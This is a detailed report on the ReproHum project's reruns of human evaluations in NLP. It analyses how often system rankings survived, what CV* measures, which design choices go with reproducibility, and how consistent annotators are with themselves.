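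The protocol also bars laboratories from contacting the original authors or discussing a rerun with any other laboratory. They send their questions to the ReproHum team, which has already collected whatever the authors could supply. If one laboratory heard another's results, it might adjust its own procedure, and agreement between them would then mean less.

If the original annotators were paid, the new ones receive a wage set by a common rule. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), a report on one of the first reruns, gives the wage in Germany as 18 euros an hour, or 150 per cent of the minimum wage. The original study had paid about 30 dollars. In Britain, Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, paid 12 pounds an hour. The rule makes pay fair across laboratories, but pay often differs from that in the original study.

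The German rerun also shows how hard it is to match annotators. It required two native German-speaking students. The original pair had worked in Zurich and spoke Swiss German, while the new pair came from universities in Bielefeld and Munich. One of the new annotators studied public health because the team could not find enough interested NLP students.

### 2023: six experiments in twelve laboratories

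In the first round under this protocol, laboratories tried to copy every detail. The six experiments came from five papers, and half of them covered two or three criteria. Each experiment went to two laboratories.

One of the six experiments produced no usable comparison. It tested a tool that finds additions and omissions in translations, and the original team's script for calculating results had a bug. One laboratory used a corrected script from the original team, and the other fixed the bug independently. The two corrected scripts gave different counts on the original data, so Belz and Thomson left the experiment out of their overall comparison.

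Reruns could produce scores close to the originals without confirming the original findings. Lin and colleagues (2022) had evaluated summaries of Chinese customer-service conversations, and the reruns produced the lowest CV* values of the round, averaging between 3 and 10 on the three criteria. But the systems' original scores were similar to one another, and one laboratory could not confirm that the proposed method improved fluency or reduced repetition. In the other laboratory's rerun, the fluency scores for one type of summary correlated negatively with the original ones (r = −0.73).

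Chakrabarty and colleagues (2022) asked annotators whether story continuations were plausible after an idiom or a simile. The original annotators rated human-written continuations highest in both cases. Annotators in the Groningen rerun ranked them joint last in both. In a rerun at the company trivago, they came first after similes and a close second after idioms. All three runs produced different rankings.

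The largest reversal came in the reruns of Puduppully and Lapata's (2021) study of basketball reports. One of the five sources of reports was a template system, which fills fixed sentence patterns with data. On a scale from −100 to 100, its grammaticality score was −62 in the original study, −23 in the Chicago rerun and +17 in the Tilburg rerun. The template came last on all three criteria in the original and in Chicago but first on all three in Tilburg, so all 12 comparisons between it and another source reversed there. Of the other 18 comparisons, 14 kept their order in Tilburg, while in Chicago 28 of all 30 comparisons did. Neither the Tilburg team nor Belz and Thomson could explain the difference.

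In a companion experiment, annotators counted how many facts in each text the data supported or contradicted. The original annotators found an average of 0.07 contradicted facts in the human-written texts, while those in the two reruns found 1.5 and 0.7. Despite these differences, the reruns together kept 33 of 40 pairs in their original order.

### The speech experiment with swapped labels

Lux and Vu (2022) tested a method for training speech synthesisers on little data. They applied it to two existing designs, FastSpeech and Tacotron, and asked listeners whether the new version or a baseline sounded more natural in German. The table gives the percentage of judgements in favour of each. In the rest, listeners expressed no preference.

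| Version preferred | Original | Zurich rerun | Darmstadt rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech, baseline | 31.3 | 12.0 | 13.1 |
| FastSpeech, new method | 25.3 | 50.0 | 40.5 |
| Tacotron, baseline | 11.0 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
| Tacotron, new method | 52.0 | 29.3 | 25.7 |

As labelled, the Zurich results do not correlate with the original (r = 0.001). But Zurich's FastSpeech figures, 12 and 50, closely match the original Tacotron figures, 11 and 52. The Zurich team noticed that swapping the two labels made the results agree with the original. With the swap, the correlation rises to 0.99 for Zurich and from 0.26 to 0.83 for Darmstadt, and the mean CV* across the three runs falls from 41 to 15.

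A swap chosen after seeing the results will always look better than the labelling it replaces, so the improvement in one rerun would be weak evidence. The same swap also improved a second, separate rerun, which is stronger evidence. Belz and Thomson think somebody probably mixed up the audio files, but they do not know when, or which scores belong to which system. The agreement between Zurich and Darmstadt cannot settle this, because ReproHum gave both of them the material they worked from.

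After the swap, listeners in both reruns prefer the new method on Tacotron, as the original listeners did. On FastSpeech, where the original listeners preferred the baseline, listeners in Zurich also prefer it by a tiny margin, but those in Darmstadt prefer the new method. The label error therefore explains most but not all of the mismatch.

### 2024 and 2025: smaller experiments, looser copying

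The reruns did not copy the original studies exactly. Laboratories fixed bugs in different ways, chose different results to compare, and sometimes used different interfaces or told annotators that the study was a rerun. They also recruited very different numbers of people. One original study, for example, had 34 listeners, while its rerun in Darmstadt had 37 and its rerun in Zurich had 157.

For the second batch, the project accepted minor differences, reasoning that a sound evaluation should withstand them. When a detail was unclear, the partner laboratories drafted a solution, the ReproHum team moderated it, and both laboratories then used the same version. The project also reduced each rerun to one criterion on one dataset, to stretch its budget and balance the kinds of experiment. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reported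 partner laboratories' 14 reruns of nine experiments, and Belz and colleagues added eight more in 2025.

Shared solutions make reruns easier to compare, but they can also make two laboratories' results agree for reasons unrelated to the systems. Liu and colleagues (2021) compared the fluency of their text generator, DExperts, with that of four others. In two of the four comparisons, the original annotators most often judged both texts equally fluent. Those were the two comparisons that changed in both reruns, where annotators chose a winner more often. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, who ran one of the reruns, concluded in *ReproHum #0927-03* that they could not reproduce the original results. The two reruns agreed with each other on three of the four comparisons, and with the original on only two. The new annotators may have been more decisive, or something in the shared setup may have discouraged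 ties.

### Four experiments with different outcomes

The clearest success was *Factorising Meaning and Form for Intent-Preserving Paraphrasing* by Hosking and Lapata (2021). Annotators saw a question with two rewordings and picked the one closer in meaning. Scores could range from −100 for a system that lost every comparison to 100 for one that won them all.

| System | Original | Heidelberg rerun | Chicago rerun |
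|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| Separator | −6 | −3 | 1 |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −9 | −13 |
| DiPS | −39 | −46 | −45 |

All six pairs kept their order in both reruns. In Chicago, Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, recruited through a different crowdsourcing platform, admitted people from four countries instead of two, and paid about 15 dollars an hour instead of 10.50. They collected 3,600 judgements, enough to make even the smallest difference, between Separator and Latent BoW, statistically significant.

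The reruns confirmed only part of the paper's argument for its new system, Separator. The paper acknowledges that the older VAE preserved meaning better, but argues that Separator varied the wording much more while still preserving meaning better than the other two systems. ReproHum repeated only the meaning criterion, so the reruns did not test the claim about variety.

Feng and colleagues' *Language Model as an Annotator* (2021) had a much less consistent outcome. Four annotators rated ten summaries of long meetings from each source, scoring how informative they were from 1 to 5. PGN is a basic summariser. The four versions with a suffix add information extracted by a language model, and DALL combines all the additions.

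| Source | Original | Bielefeld rerun | Prague rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summary | 4.70 | 2.40 | 4.60 |
| HMNet | 3.52 | 2.20 | 2.68 |
| PGN (DALL) | 3.33 | 2.52 | 1.85 |
| PGN (DKE) | 3.20 | 2.18 | 1.93 |
| PGN (DRD) | 3.15 | 3.00 | 1.90 |
| PGN (DTS) | 3.05 | 2.27 | 1.85 |
| PGN | 2.92 | 2.18 | 1.53 |

The Bielefeld rerun preserved the original order of 12 of the 21 pairs, and the Prague rerun preserved 18. In Bielefeld, the reference summaries lost their clear lead and came third. In Prague, they stayed far ahead, and the three pairs that were not preserved all involved PGN (DALL), which tied with or fell behind the three simpler versions. The gaps in those pairs were at most 0.08 points. Prague's annotators were harsher on everything except the references, so their results were further from the original by CV* than Bielefeld's (71 against 52), even though they preserved more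 of the ranking.

In both reruns, PGN with all the additions again beat plain PGN, which is one comparison that matters to the paper. The margin was 0.41 points originally, 0.34 in Bielefeld and 0.32 in Prague. Neither rerun supports the claim that combining the additions works better than using the best one alone. A count of 12 or 18 pairs out of 21 weights every pair equally, whether the paper's argument depends on it or the paper never mentions it.

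In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020), Atanasova and colleagues asked three annotators to rank explanations of a fact-check by how well they covered the important points. One explanation was written by humans and the others came from two models, Explain-MT and Explain-Extr. Explain-MT is trained to judge a claim and explain the judgement at the same time, while Explain-Extr is trained only to explain. The human-written explanation had an average rank of 1.48, Explain-MT 1.68 and Explain-Extr 1.89 (lower is better).

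Loakman and Lin recruited three doctoral students with experience of similar tasks and got averages of 1.58 for the human-written explanation, 1.83 for Explain-MT and 2.03 for Explain-Extr, which preserved the original order of all three pairs. Gao, Ruan and Wan reran the same experiment in *ReproHum #0087-01* and preserved the order of only one pair. Their averages were 2.18, 1.62 and 1.93, so the human-written explanation dropped from first place to last. Explain-MT ranked ahead of Explain-Extr in both reruns, and this is the comparison that tests the original authors' method.

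In the successful rerun, one of Loakman and Lin's three annotators preferred Explain-MT to the human-written text, so the rerun's agreement with the published order at the top depended on the other two. The original scores are also uncertain, because both teams recalculated them from the raw annotations and neither could match the published values or each other's.

Reif and colleagues' *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models* (2022) had the worst result of the four. Annotators rated how well a rewritten sentence preserved the meaning of the source on a slider from 0 to 100. The paper shows the averages only in a bar chart, so the rerun team in Prague estimated them by counting pixels.

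| System | Original | Prague rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 90.3 | 45.8 |
| Unsupervised translation | 86.8 | 73.3 |
| Augmented zero-shot | 86.5 | 65.1 |
| Dual RL | 85.3 | 68.2 |
| Human | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| Zero-shot | 69.7 | 49.4 |

Only 6 of 15 pairs of systems kept their order, fewer than expected by chance. Paraphrase fell from first to last, an unexplained change that accounts for five of the nine lost pairs. The other four are all among the four systems in the middle of the table, which the original annotators had placed within 1.5 points of one another, differences too small to rely on. All four of these systems beat zero-shot by more than 15 points in both evaluations. One of them, augmented zero-shot, is the paper's own method, and it led plain zero-shot by 17 points in the original and 16 in the rerun.

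### How many pairs kept their order

The table covers every second-batch experiment that has a published rerun, including the story study that Florescu and colleagues reran outside the partnership. The pair counts come from Belz and Thomson and from Belz and colleagues. The totals, and all calculations below that use them, are this report's own.

| Original study | Criterion | Systems | Pairs kept in each rerun |
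|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and Lapata (2021) | Meaning preserved | 4 | 6 of 6, 6 of 6 |
| Hosking and colleagues (2022) | Meaning preserved | 4 | 6 of 6, 6 of 6 |
| August and colleagues (2022), A | Fluency | 3 | 3 of 3, 3 of 3 |
| Yao and colleagues | Readability | 3 | 3 of 3, 3 of 3 |
| Bai and colleagues (2021) | Informativeness | 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Shardlow and Nawaz (2019) | Ease of understanding | 4 | 6 of 6 |
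| Castro Ferreira and colleagues (2018) | Clarity | 6 | 12 of 15 |
| Kasner and Dušek (2022) | Number of repetitions | 6 | 11 of 15 |
| Feng and colleagues (2021) | Informativeness | 7 | 12 of 21, 18 of 21 |
| Atanasova and colleagues (2020) | Coverage | 3 | 3 of 3, 1 of 3 |
| Gabriel and colleagues (2022) | Social acceptability | 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Liu and colleagues (2021) | Fluency | 5 | 2 of 4, 2 of 4 |
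| Gu and colleagues (2022) | Overall quality | 2 | 1 of 1, 0 of 1 |
| Reif and colleagues (2022) | Meaning preserved | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| August and colleagues (2022), B | Factual errors | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| **Total** | | | **119 of 157** |

Overall, the 23 reruns kept 76 per cent of pairs, and 12 of them kept every pair. The entry for August and colleagues' factual errors counts only errors that both annotators found. Including errors that only one annotator found would lower the overall percentage by less than a point.

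Including the earlier rounds lowers the figure to 69 per cent across all three groups. In the four of six experiments with published scores from 2023, the reruns kept 90 of 128 pairs, or 70 per cent. That share varies between 69 and 72 per cent, depending on whether one swaps the speech labels and which of two values one accepts for a score that a rerun team recalculated. The company and translation studies from 2021 kept 55 of 96 pairs, or 57 per cent.

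The rise from 57 to 76 per cent is not evidence of progress in the field, because the original papers date from overlapping years and each round reran different studies. The corrections that ReproHum planned for the second batch may also have contributed to the rise.

### What the 76 per cent means

Random orderings would keep half of the pairs in their original order, so 76 per cent is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The same figure would result if about half of the comparisons were completely stable and the rest were decided at random. Full rankings give a more favourable impression. Twelve of the 23 reruns reproduced the whole original ranking, whereas fewer than three would have done so if every rerun had ordered its systems at random.

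An experiment with seven systems contributes 21 pairs per rerun, while one with two systems contributes only one, so the four experiments with six or seven systems supply 87 of the 157 pairs. In those four, 68 per cent of pairs survived, compared with 86 per cent in the other eleven. The overall figure changes little when the results are reweighted. It is 77 per cent if every rerun counts equally and 75 per cent if every experiment does.

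The difference between large and small experiments probably reflects how close the systems were. With more systems on the same scale, more pairs have similar scores, and many of the lost pairs did. Kasner and Dušek had counted needless repetitions in the output of six systems. Three had none, one had a single repetition, and the other two had 41 and 79. The counts were far higher in the rerun, from 9 to 156. Even so, all four lost pairs were among the systems that originally had one repetition or none, and the two repetitive systems were again clearly the worst.

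Of the 38 lost pairs in the whole table, 12 involved a tie in one of the two runs. Leaving those 12 out raises the survival rate to 82 per cent, but this removes only losses, because a tied pair counts as kept only if it ties again. The remaining pairs still include narrow differences that came out the same way twice by chance, so 82 per cent is a generous estimate.

Six of the experiments include human-written texts, which most people would expect to beat the systems. The reruns kept 25 of the 33 pairs that involve such texts, or 76 per cent, the same as the overall figure, so these comparisons do not appear to have inflated it. The human-written explanations and meeting summaries that lost their lead show that annotators do not reliably put human writing first.

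The eight experiments that were rerun twice give no sign that the original evaluations were less trustworthy than the reruns, though the sample is small. Researchers have an interest in their own system winning, and journals and conferences prefer papers in which it does. If that had distorted the original scores, two independent reruns should agree with each other more often than with the original. In these experiments, the reruns agreed with each other on 33 of 47 pairs (70 per cent) and with the original on 75 of 94 (80 per cent). Without Feng and colleagues' experiment, which supplies nearly half of these pairs, the figures are 85 and 87 per cent. Ordinary variation between small groups of annotators would produce the same pattern.

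One rerun is not enough to confirm or refute a published result. Loakman and Lin's rerun reproduced Atanasova and colleagues' ranking, but Gao and colleagues' rerun did not. Seven of the 15 experiments have only one published rerun, including the two with the lowest survival rates, those of Reif and colleagues and of August and colleagues on factual errors.

Some of these gaps may never be filled. ReproHum planned more than 50 coordinated reruns, but the three overviews from 2023 to 2025 report 34 by partner laboratories. Its funding ended in May 2024. Belz and colleagues described the 2025 round as probably the last, though a second rerun of Reif and colleagues' experiment was still to come. They also promised to release the project's data. No final analysis of the full set appears to have been published by December 2026.

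The systems in the table come from papers published between 2018 and 2022, and many made obvious mistakes. Current language models write far more fluently, and the differences between two of them are often subtle. Many of the differences that did not hold up in the reruns were between systems with similar scores, so an evaluation of the same size comparing two current models would probably be less likely to produce the same result twice.

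## Which design choices go with failure

Some rerun experiments gave nearly the same scores every time, while others gave very different ones. Belz and colleagues looked for design features that go with the difference. Their 2025 overview lists 26 experiments from the last three shared tasks, with the CV* of each, the number of annotators, the answers they could choose from, and whether they compared outputs or rated them one at a time.

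According to the overview, CV* tends to be lower when an evaluation uses more annotators, fewer possible answers or relative judgement. The table below compares those three patterns with the rankings. Its last column gives the average share of system pairs that kept their order in the 23 second-batch reruns, with each rerun weighted equally.

| Design | Experiments | Median CV* | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
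| Seven or more annotators | 14 | 13.2 | 85% |
| Fewer than seven | 12 | 27.5 | 71% |
| Three or fewer possible answers | 17 | 15.7 | 72% |
| More than three | 9 | 26.9 | 84% |
| Relative judgement | 11 | 20.5 | 78% |
| Direct rating | 10 | 18.2 | 76% |

The last two rows leave out five experiments in which annotators counted or labelled things. Only the number of annotators is associated with both steadier scores and steadier rankings. Experiments with few possible answers had steadier scores but kept fewer pairs in the same order. Relative judgement had a lower mean CV* than direct rating (16.35 against 23.06), but its median was slightly higher and its rankings were hardly more stable.

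### Number of annotators

Of the 14 experiments with seven or more annotators, 13 have a CV* under 23. Only 4 of the 12 smaller ones do, and three of those four come from one study, by Lin and colleagues. (Where nobody knows the original number, these counts use the reruns.)

Averaging explains much of the advantage of larger panels. If one annotator rates everything a point lower than the others would, the mean of a two-person panel drops by half a point, while the mean of a 60-person panel drops by less than 0.02. Two large panels from the same population should therefore give similar means. Size does not help if the two panels come from populations with different standards.

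The gap between large and small panels is smaller when the 2023 reruns are included. Across both batches, experiments with large panels kept about 77 per cent of their pairwise rankings, and those with small panels kept 67 per cent.

Small panels can also give steady scores. Lin and colleagues' experiment on non-redundancy, or how little a summary repeats itself, used three annotators and had a CV* of only 2.83, although one of its reruns did not confirm the finding. Even with a large panel, steady scores do not guarantee a stable ranking. Castro Ferreira and colleagues' experiment used 60 annotators and had a CV* of 3.44. All the systems scored between 4.6 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and the rerun did not reproduce the result for three of the 15 pairs of systems.

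Puduppully and Lapata's comparison of basketball reports had more than 200 annotators, yet the template system went from last place to first in the Tilburg rerun. Although the panel was large, only three people judged each pair of texts.

### Relative judgement and strict annotators

Most of the relative experiments also had large panels, and most of the direct ones had small panels. Separating the two properties reverses the result. The table gives the mean CV*, with the number of experiments in brackets.

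| | Relative judgement | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more annotators | 13.1 (9) | 7.0 (2) |
| Fewer than seven | 31.0 (2) | 27.1 (8) |
| All | 16.35 (11) | 23.06 (10) |

Direct rating has the lower mean in both the large panels and the small ones, so the overall gap of 6.7 points could come entirely from the number of annotators. The lower means are not evidence that direct rating is better, because two of the four groups contain only two experiments each.

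Mathematically, relative judgement should also give a lower CV* than direct rating. Suppose the original annotators rate two outputs *a* and *b*, and new annotators rate everything *s* points lower. The ratings become *a* − *s* and *b* − *s*, but the difference between them is still *a* − *b*. Annotators who only have to pick the better output therefore make the same choice as before.

In the story study, the original readability scores, after subtracting the scale's minimum of 1, were 3.71 for the new system, 3.08 for PAQ and 3.95 for the human-written pairs. If a new pool scored each exactly 0.8 points lower, CV* would be 24.1, 29.8 and 22.5, or 25.4 on average. Braun's annotators scored 0.79 points lower on average, and the mean CV* was 25.85. Uniform strictness would produce nearly all of that figure. If a uniformly stricter pool had compared the pairs instead of scoring them, its choices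 would have matched the original ones and CV* would have been zero.

CV* does not distinguish a harmless uniform shift in scores from real disagreement. In the rerun of Reif and colleagues' study, scores fell by an average of 21 points on a 0 to 100 scale. If every system's score had fallen by that amount, the systems would have stayed in the same order and CV* would have been 29.1. In the actual rerun, nine of the 15 pairs of systems did not keep their order, and CV* was 29.86.

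In many relative designs, the scoring rules also prevent all the systems' scores from rising or falling together. In Hosking and Lapata's experiment, each comparison gave one system a point and took a point from the other, and every system appeared in the same number of comparisons, so the scores must add up to zero. The original scores of 58, −6, −12 and −39 add up to 1 because of rounding, and the scores in the two reruns add up to −1 and 0. One system's score can rise only if another's falls, whereas a direct-rating panel can lower every score at once.

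This can make even a failed rerun look acceptable. Bai and colleagues' annotators picked the best and worst of four summaries, and the systems' scores ran from −0.18 to 0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1. If a rerun had found no difference between the systems, with every score at zero, the mean CV* would have been 15.6. If every score had changed sign, reversing the whole ranking, it would have been 31.4, only just in the poor range. The actual rerun had a mean CV* of 1.08 and was a clear success. But in Puduppully and Lapata's relative experiment, the template moved from last to first, and the CV* values were still only 20 to 22.

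Allowing ties brings back some of the strictness problem, because annotators also differ in how readily they call two outputs equal. Gu and colleagues' annotators could rank both summaries 1 if the two were identical. Without ties, the two systems' average ranks would add up to 3. The sum is 2.95 in the original and in one rerun, but 2.60 in the other rerun, which implies that its annotators ranked both summaries first in about 40 per cent of comparisons instead of 5 per cent. Those extra ties improved both systems' averages, which helps to explain why the rerun that kept the original order has the worse CV*.

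People may still find it easier to compare outputs than to rate them, since they don't have to decide what a 4 means. But a comparison can't show whether the better of two systems is any good.

### Three experiments on preserving meaning

Three experiments evaluated how well a rewritten sentence kept the meaning of the original. Two of them, one by Hosking and Lapata and a follow-up by Hosking and colleagues, used relative judgement and had CV* values of 4.11 and 6.15. The third, by Reif and colleagues, used direct rating on a slider and had a CV* of 29.86. Belz and colleagues include this contrast in their evidence on combinations of design properties.

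The experiments differ in more than the form of judgement, though. The two that used relative judgements share a lead author and have nearly the same design. Their reruns had 120 or 180 annotators, while Reif and colleagues' study and its rerun had six each. *ReproHum #0669-08* (Onderková, Lango and colleagues, 2025) reports that the six original annotators were professionals who first rated ten practice examples and could ask the researchers questions. The rerun recruited crowdworkers and had no practice session.

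Onderková and colleagues suspect that the missing practice session made a difference. The systems had to make sentences more positive, and annotators had to judge whether the meaning survived apart from that change, which is confusing without guidance. The annotators in the rerun agreed only slightly more than chance (alpha = 0.10). The original study did not report agreement, so nobody can tell whether the practice session had improved it.

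Hosking and Lapata's outputs were also unusually easy to compare. Steen and Markert (2025), who carried out the Heidelberg rerun, found in *ReproHum #0744-02* that 46 per cent of the outputs from VAE, the top system, were exact copies of the input and so obviously preserved its meaning. Many outputs from the bottom system, DiPS, had a placeholder where a word should have been.

Steen and Markert then replaced the annotators with a simple rule. It selects an exact copy of the input first, then an output without a placeholder, and otherwise selects at random. The rule ranked VAE first and DiPS last, as the annotators had, with scores close to theirs. The only difference in the ranking was that the two similar systems in the middle swapped places. Almost any careful design would probably have reproduced the top and bottom of this ranking. Steen and Markert warn against treating the result as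 a guide to best practice.

### Counting rare errors

The two worst CV* values in the table both come from counting tasks. Puduppully and Lapata's count of contradicted facts has a CV* of 84.78, despite more than 130 annotators in every run, and Kasner and Dušek's count of repetitions has 149.72. But in the third counting task, the annotators who counted contradicted facts also counted supported facts, in the same sentences and on the same form, and the CV* was only 11.88.

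The main difference is that contradicted facts were rare. The template system's average number of supported facts varied by 1.3 across the three runs, from 6.27 to 7.57. For human-written texts, the average number of contradicted facts varied by about 1.5, from a low near zero. CV* divides by the mean, so it is 13 in the first case and 119 in the second, although the averages varied by similar amounts.

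Scores of zero are an even bigger problem. Three of Kasner and Dušek's systems had no repetitions in the original evaluation and 9, 10 and 13 in the rerun, yet CV* is 199.4 for all three. Whenever one of two scores is zero, the difference between them is exactly twice their mean, so CV* would have been the same for a single repetition or a thousand.

The rankings held up much better. Correlations between the runs were 0.83 or higher for contradicted facts and 0.99 for repetitions.

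The annotators did disagree about what to count, however. Belz and Thomson note that in earlier work on the same basketball data, people needed explicit instructions on what counts as a number, since some included words such as "first" and others did not. When errors are rare, a small difference in definition can multiply the total. The disagreement also affected findings. The original study found significantly fewer contradicted facts in the new system's output than in that of two other systems. One rerun confirmed this for only one of the two comparisons, and the other rerun confirmed it for neither.

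### Number of possible answers

Belz and colleagues report that seven of the eight experiments with a CV* under 11 offered three or fewer possible answers. Their table shows nine experiments with a CV* under 11, so the figure is seven of nine. Since 17 of all 26 experiments offered three or fewer answers, nine experiments chosen at random would include about six of them.

Offering fewer answers could make scores steadier because it leaves less room for personal habits, such as never giving top marks. But a coarse scale also hides small differences between outputs, which could make close rankings less stable and would fit the lower share of pairs kept. The exceptions are also large. A yes-or-no question about factual errors has a CV* of 58.71, while Castro Ferreira and colleagues' seven-point scale has one of the lowest values in the table.

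In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students rated the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The reliability of the panel's average, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively, so a wider range made almost no difference. The students could give fractions on all three scales, so the experiment tested the range of numbers more than the number of choices. It also measured agreement within one panel. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people rated language outputs more consistently on finer scales, which is the opposite of the pattern in the reruns.

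### Harder tasks

Belz and colleagues also report worse reproducibility for tasks that require more thought. One example is the yes-or-no question about factual errors in scientific definitions, for which two annotators could search the internet. Another, from the 2024 overview, is rating how well a short summary covers a meeting transcript of many pages. Annotators have more chances to diverge when a task has several steps, since one may search longer than another or remember a different part of the meeting.

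The table has no column for difficulty, so the claim that reruns of hard tasks fail more often depends on examples, and it is easy to call a task hard after its rerun has failed. Belz and colleagues give Reif and colleagues' experiment, in which annotators judged meaning, as an example of a hard task. But Hosking and Lapata's annotators also judged meaning, and their scores were among the most stable.

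Comparing criteria within a single study is fairer, because the annotators and outputs stay the same. In the first rerun of the story study, by Florescu and colleagues, the mean CV* was 4.8 for readability, 14.4 for the relevance of the question and 22.6 for the relevance of the answer. These values fit the claim, since judging relevance requires reading the story. Lin and colleagues' study does not fit, because fluency, which seems the simplest of the three criteria, has the highest CV*. The CV* values for Puduppully and Lapata's three relative criteria are within two points of each other.

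### How strong the evidence is

The 26 experiments come from only 18 papers, and five of the experiments come from Puduppully and Lapata. Belz and colleagues ran no significance tests on the patterns, and they chose cut-offs such as 11 and 23 after seeing the results. Some CV* values cover two runs and others three, which makes them hard to compare.

Their most striking pattern is that all seven relative experiments with a large panel, few possible answers and a criterion of general quality have a CV* under 22. But two of the seven, by Hosking and his co-authors, are near copies of each other, and in two more, by Puduppully and Lapata, the template rose from last place to first. A fifth, the speech experiment, has a CV* under 22 only if the apparently swapped labels are swapped back.

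Two earlier patterns have not lasted. In 2022, experiments that asked annotators to compare an output with its source tended to do worse than those that judged the output on its own. In the final table their median CV* is better, at 18.4 against 20.5. In 2023, Belz and Thomson found better results when every run had the same number of annotators, but only Lin and colleagues' study met this condition in that year's comparison. Thirteen experiments now meet it, and their median CV* is worse, at 26.9 against 15.7 for the rest.

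Belz and Thomson pointed out in 2024 that design also cannot explain why two reruns of the same experiment differ. For seven second-batch experiments, two partner laboratories each completed a rerun. In five of these, the laboratories' CV* values against the original differ by 14 to 20 points, at least twice the gap between relative judgement and direct rating.

ReproHum's organisers, Belz and colleagues, foresaw that properties could vary together, so they originally planned to compare equal numbers of experiments with and without each property, to measure its effect and test whether it depended on the others. They chose three properties: the number of annotators (up to five, or more), the difficulty of the task (low, medium or high), and whether annotators had training, expertise, both or neither.

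Treating "one of the two" as a single level gives 18 combinations of the three properties (2 × 3 × 3). The project had only 20 fully documented experiments, which did not cover all 18 combinations, so it settled for six experiments that balanced the number of annotators against each of the other two properties separately. It then had to change the plan because of flaws in the original studies. The project aimed for balance again in the second batch, but several second reruns are missing from the published results.

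The design has not settled any of the three questions. The 2025 table omits difficulty, training and expertise. It includes the number of annotators, but the published pattern divides the experiments at seven annotators instead of the planned five. The pattern holds nearly as well with the planned boundary, where 13 of the 15 larger experiments have a CV* under 23.

### What to do when designing an evaluation

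The best-supported advice is to use more than a few annotators. Both scores and rankings reproduced better with larger panels, which makes sense because averaging over more people reduces the effect of any one annotator. The reruns do not show that seven annotators works as a cutoff.

There is also a strong case, based more on arithmetic than on the reruns, for designing evaluations so that differences in annotators' strictness cancel out. To find the better system, annotators can compare outputs directly, with a fixed rule for ties. They need to rate a system directly if the aim is to measure how good it is. In that case, every annotator should rate outputs from every system, and the team should report the gaps between systems as well as their averages. In Braun's rerun, the gap between the new system and PAQ barely changed even though both scores fell.

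Teams that count errors should define exactly what counts as one and test the definition on a few outputs first. They should also not rely on totals close to zero. The contrast between supported and contradicted facts is good evidence for this, but it comes from a single study.

The evidence for simplifying tasks is weaker. Splitting a broad criterion into narrower questions, or holding a practice session before a confusing task, is sensible but nearly untested in these reruns. There is little reason to choose a scale with fewer points just to make results more reproducible.

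## Experiments that change the annotators on purpose

As Braun's rerun of the story study showed, researchers cannot tell from a single rerun why its results differ from the original's. The new annotators may come from a pool that judges differently, they may differ from the original ones by chance, as any two small groups do, or the procedure may also have changed.

A simple formula shows what is missing. Let the annotators in one pool vary in strictness with a standard deviation of σ, and let the averages of two pools differ by δ. If each run has n annotators who all rate the same outputs, the expected squared difference between the two runs' scores for a system is

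2σ²/n + δ²

The first term is luck, which alone would typically separate the two scores by about 0.35 points if σ is half a point and each run has four annotators. Any effect of a changed procedure is included in δ. A team can measure the luck by rerunning the evaluation with new annotators from the original pool and the same procedure, which makes δ zero. If a second pool's score then differs from the original by clearly more than the rerun's did, the two pools probably judge differently.

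A test–retest study, in which the same annotators judge the same items again after a delay, is cheaper. It measures how far individuals drift from their own earlier answers but not how much they differ from one another, so it gives only a minimum for the luck term. Still, if annotators often contradict themselves, a new panel will often contradict the old one, whatever pool it comes from.

### How often annotators contradict themselves

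In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched the ACL's archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of those were about machine translation.

In their own test, crowdworkers labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a message is offensive or whether one sentence follows from another, and labelled the same texts again two weeks later. The 16 people who finished both rounds gave the same label 74.2 per cent of the time. The rate was lowest for sentiment (69.2 per cent) and highest for deciding whether an expression refers to something (80.5 per cent). Individual rates ranged only from 67.5 to 81.5 per cent, so nobody stood out as especially careless or consistent.

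Two different annotators disagreed on 33.3 per cent of items, while an annotator contradicted their own earlier label on 26 per cent. Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators would therefore remain even if they all had the same tendencies. However, the team had chosen texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so labels for ordinary texts would probably be more consistent.

People are no more consistent about their own preferences, even though nobody is better placed to judge them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to questions they had really asked. One answer drew on personal information about them. Ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68 per cent. They kept their preference 74 per cent of the time when they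 had first called an answer "much better", and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". Switching to "about the same" seems to count as inconsistent here, so not every change was a reversal. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could be ten points higher or lower.

Annotators were more consistent when asked a narrower question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), they rated pairs of responses on five-point scales for form, meaning and overall. On 24 repeated pairs, shown later and in reversed order, they gave exactly the same rating 16 to 19 times, depending on the scale, and their ratings never differed by more than one point. The rate of exact repetition was about the same in the other two studies, but their annotators had fewer answers to choose from.

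Some ratings don't reflect a stable opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once in PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Annotators had to score greetings like this one, even though it is hard to say what a correct score would be.

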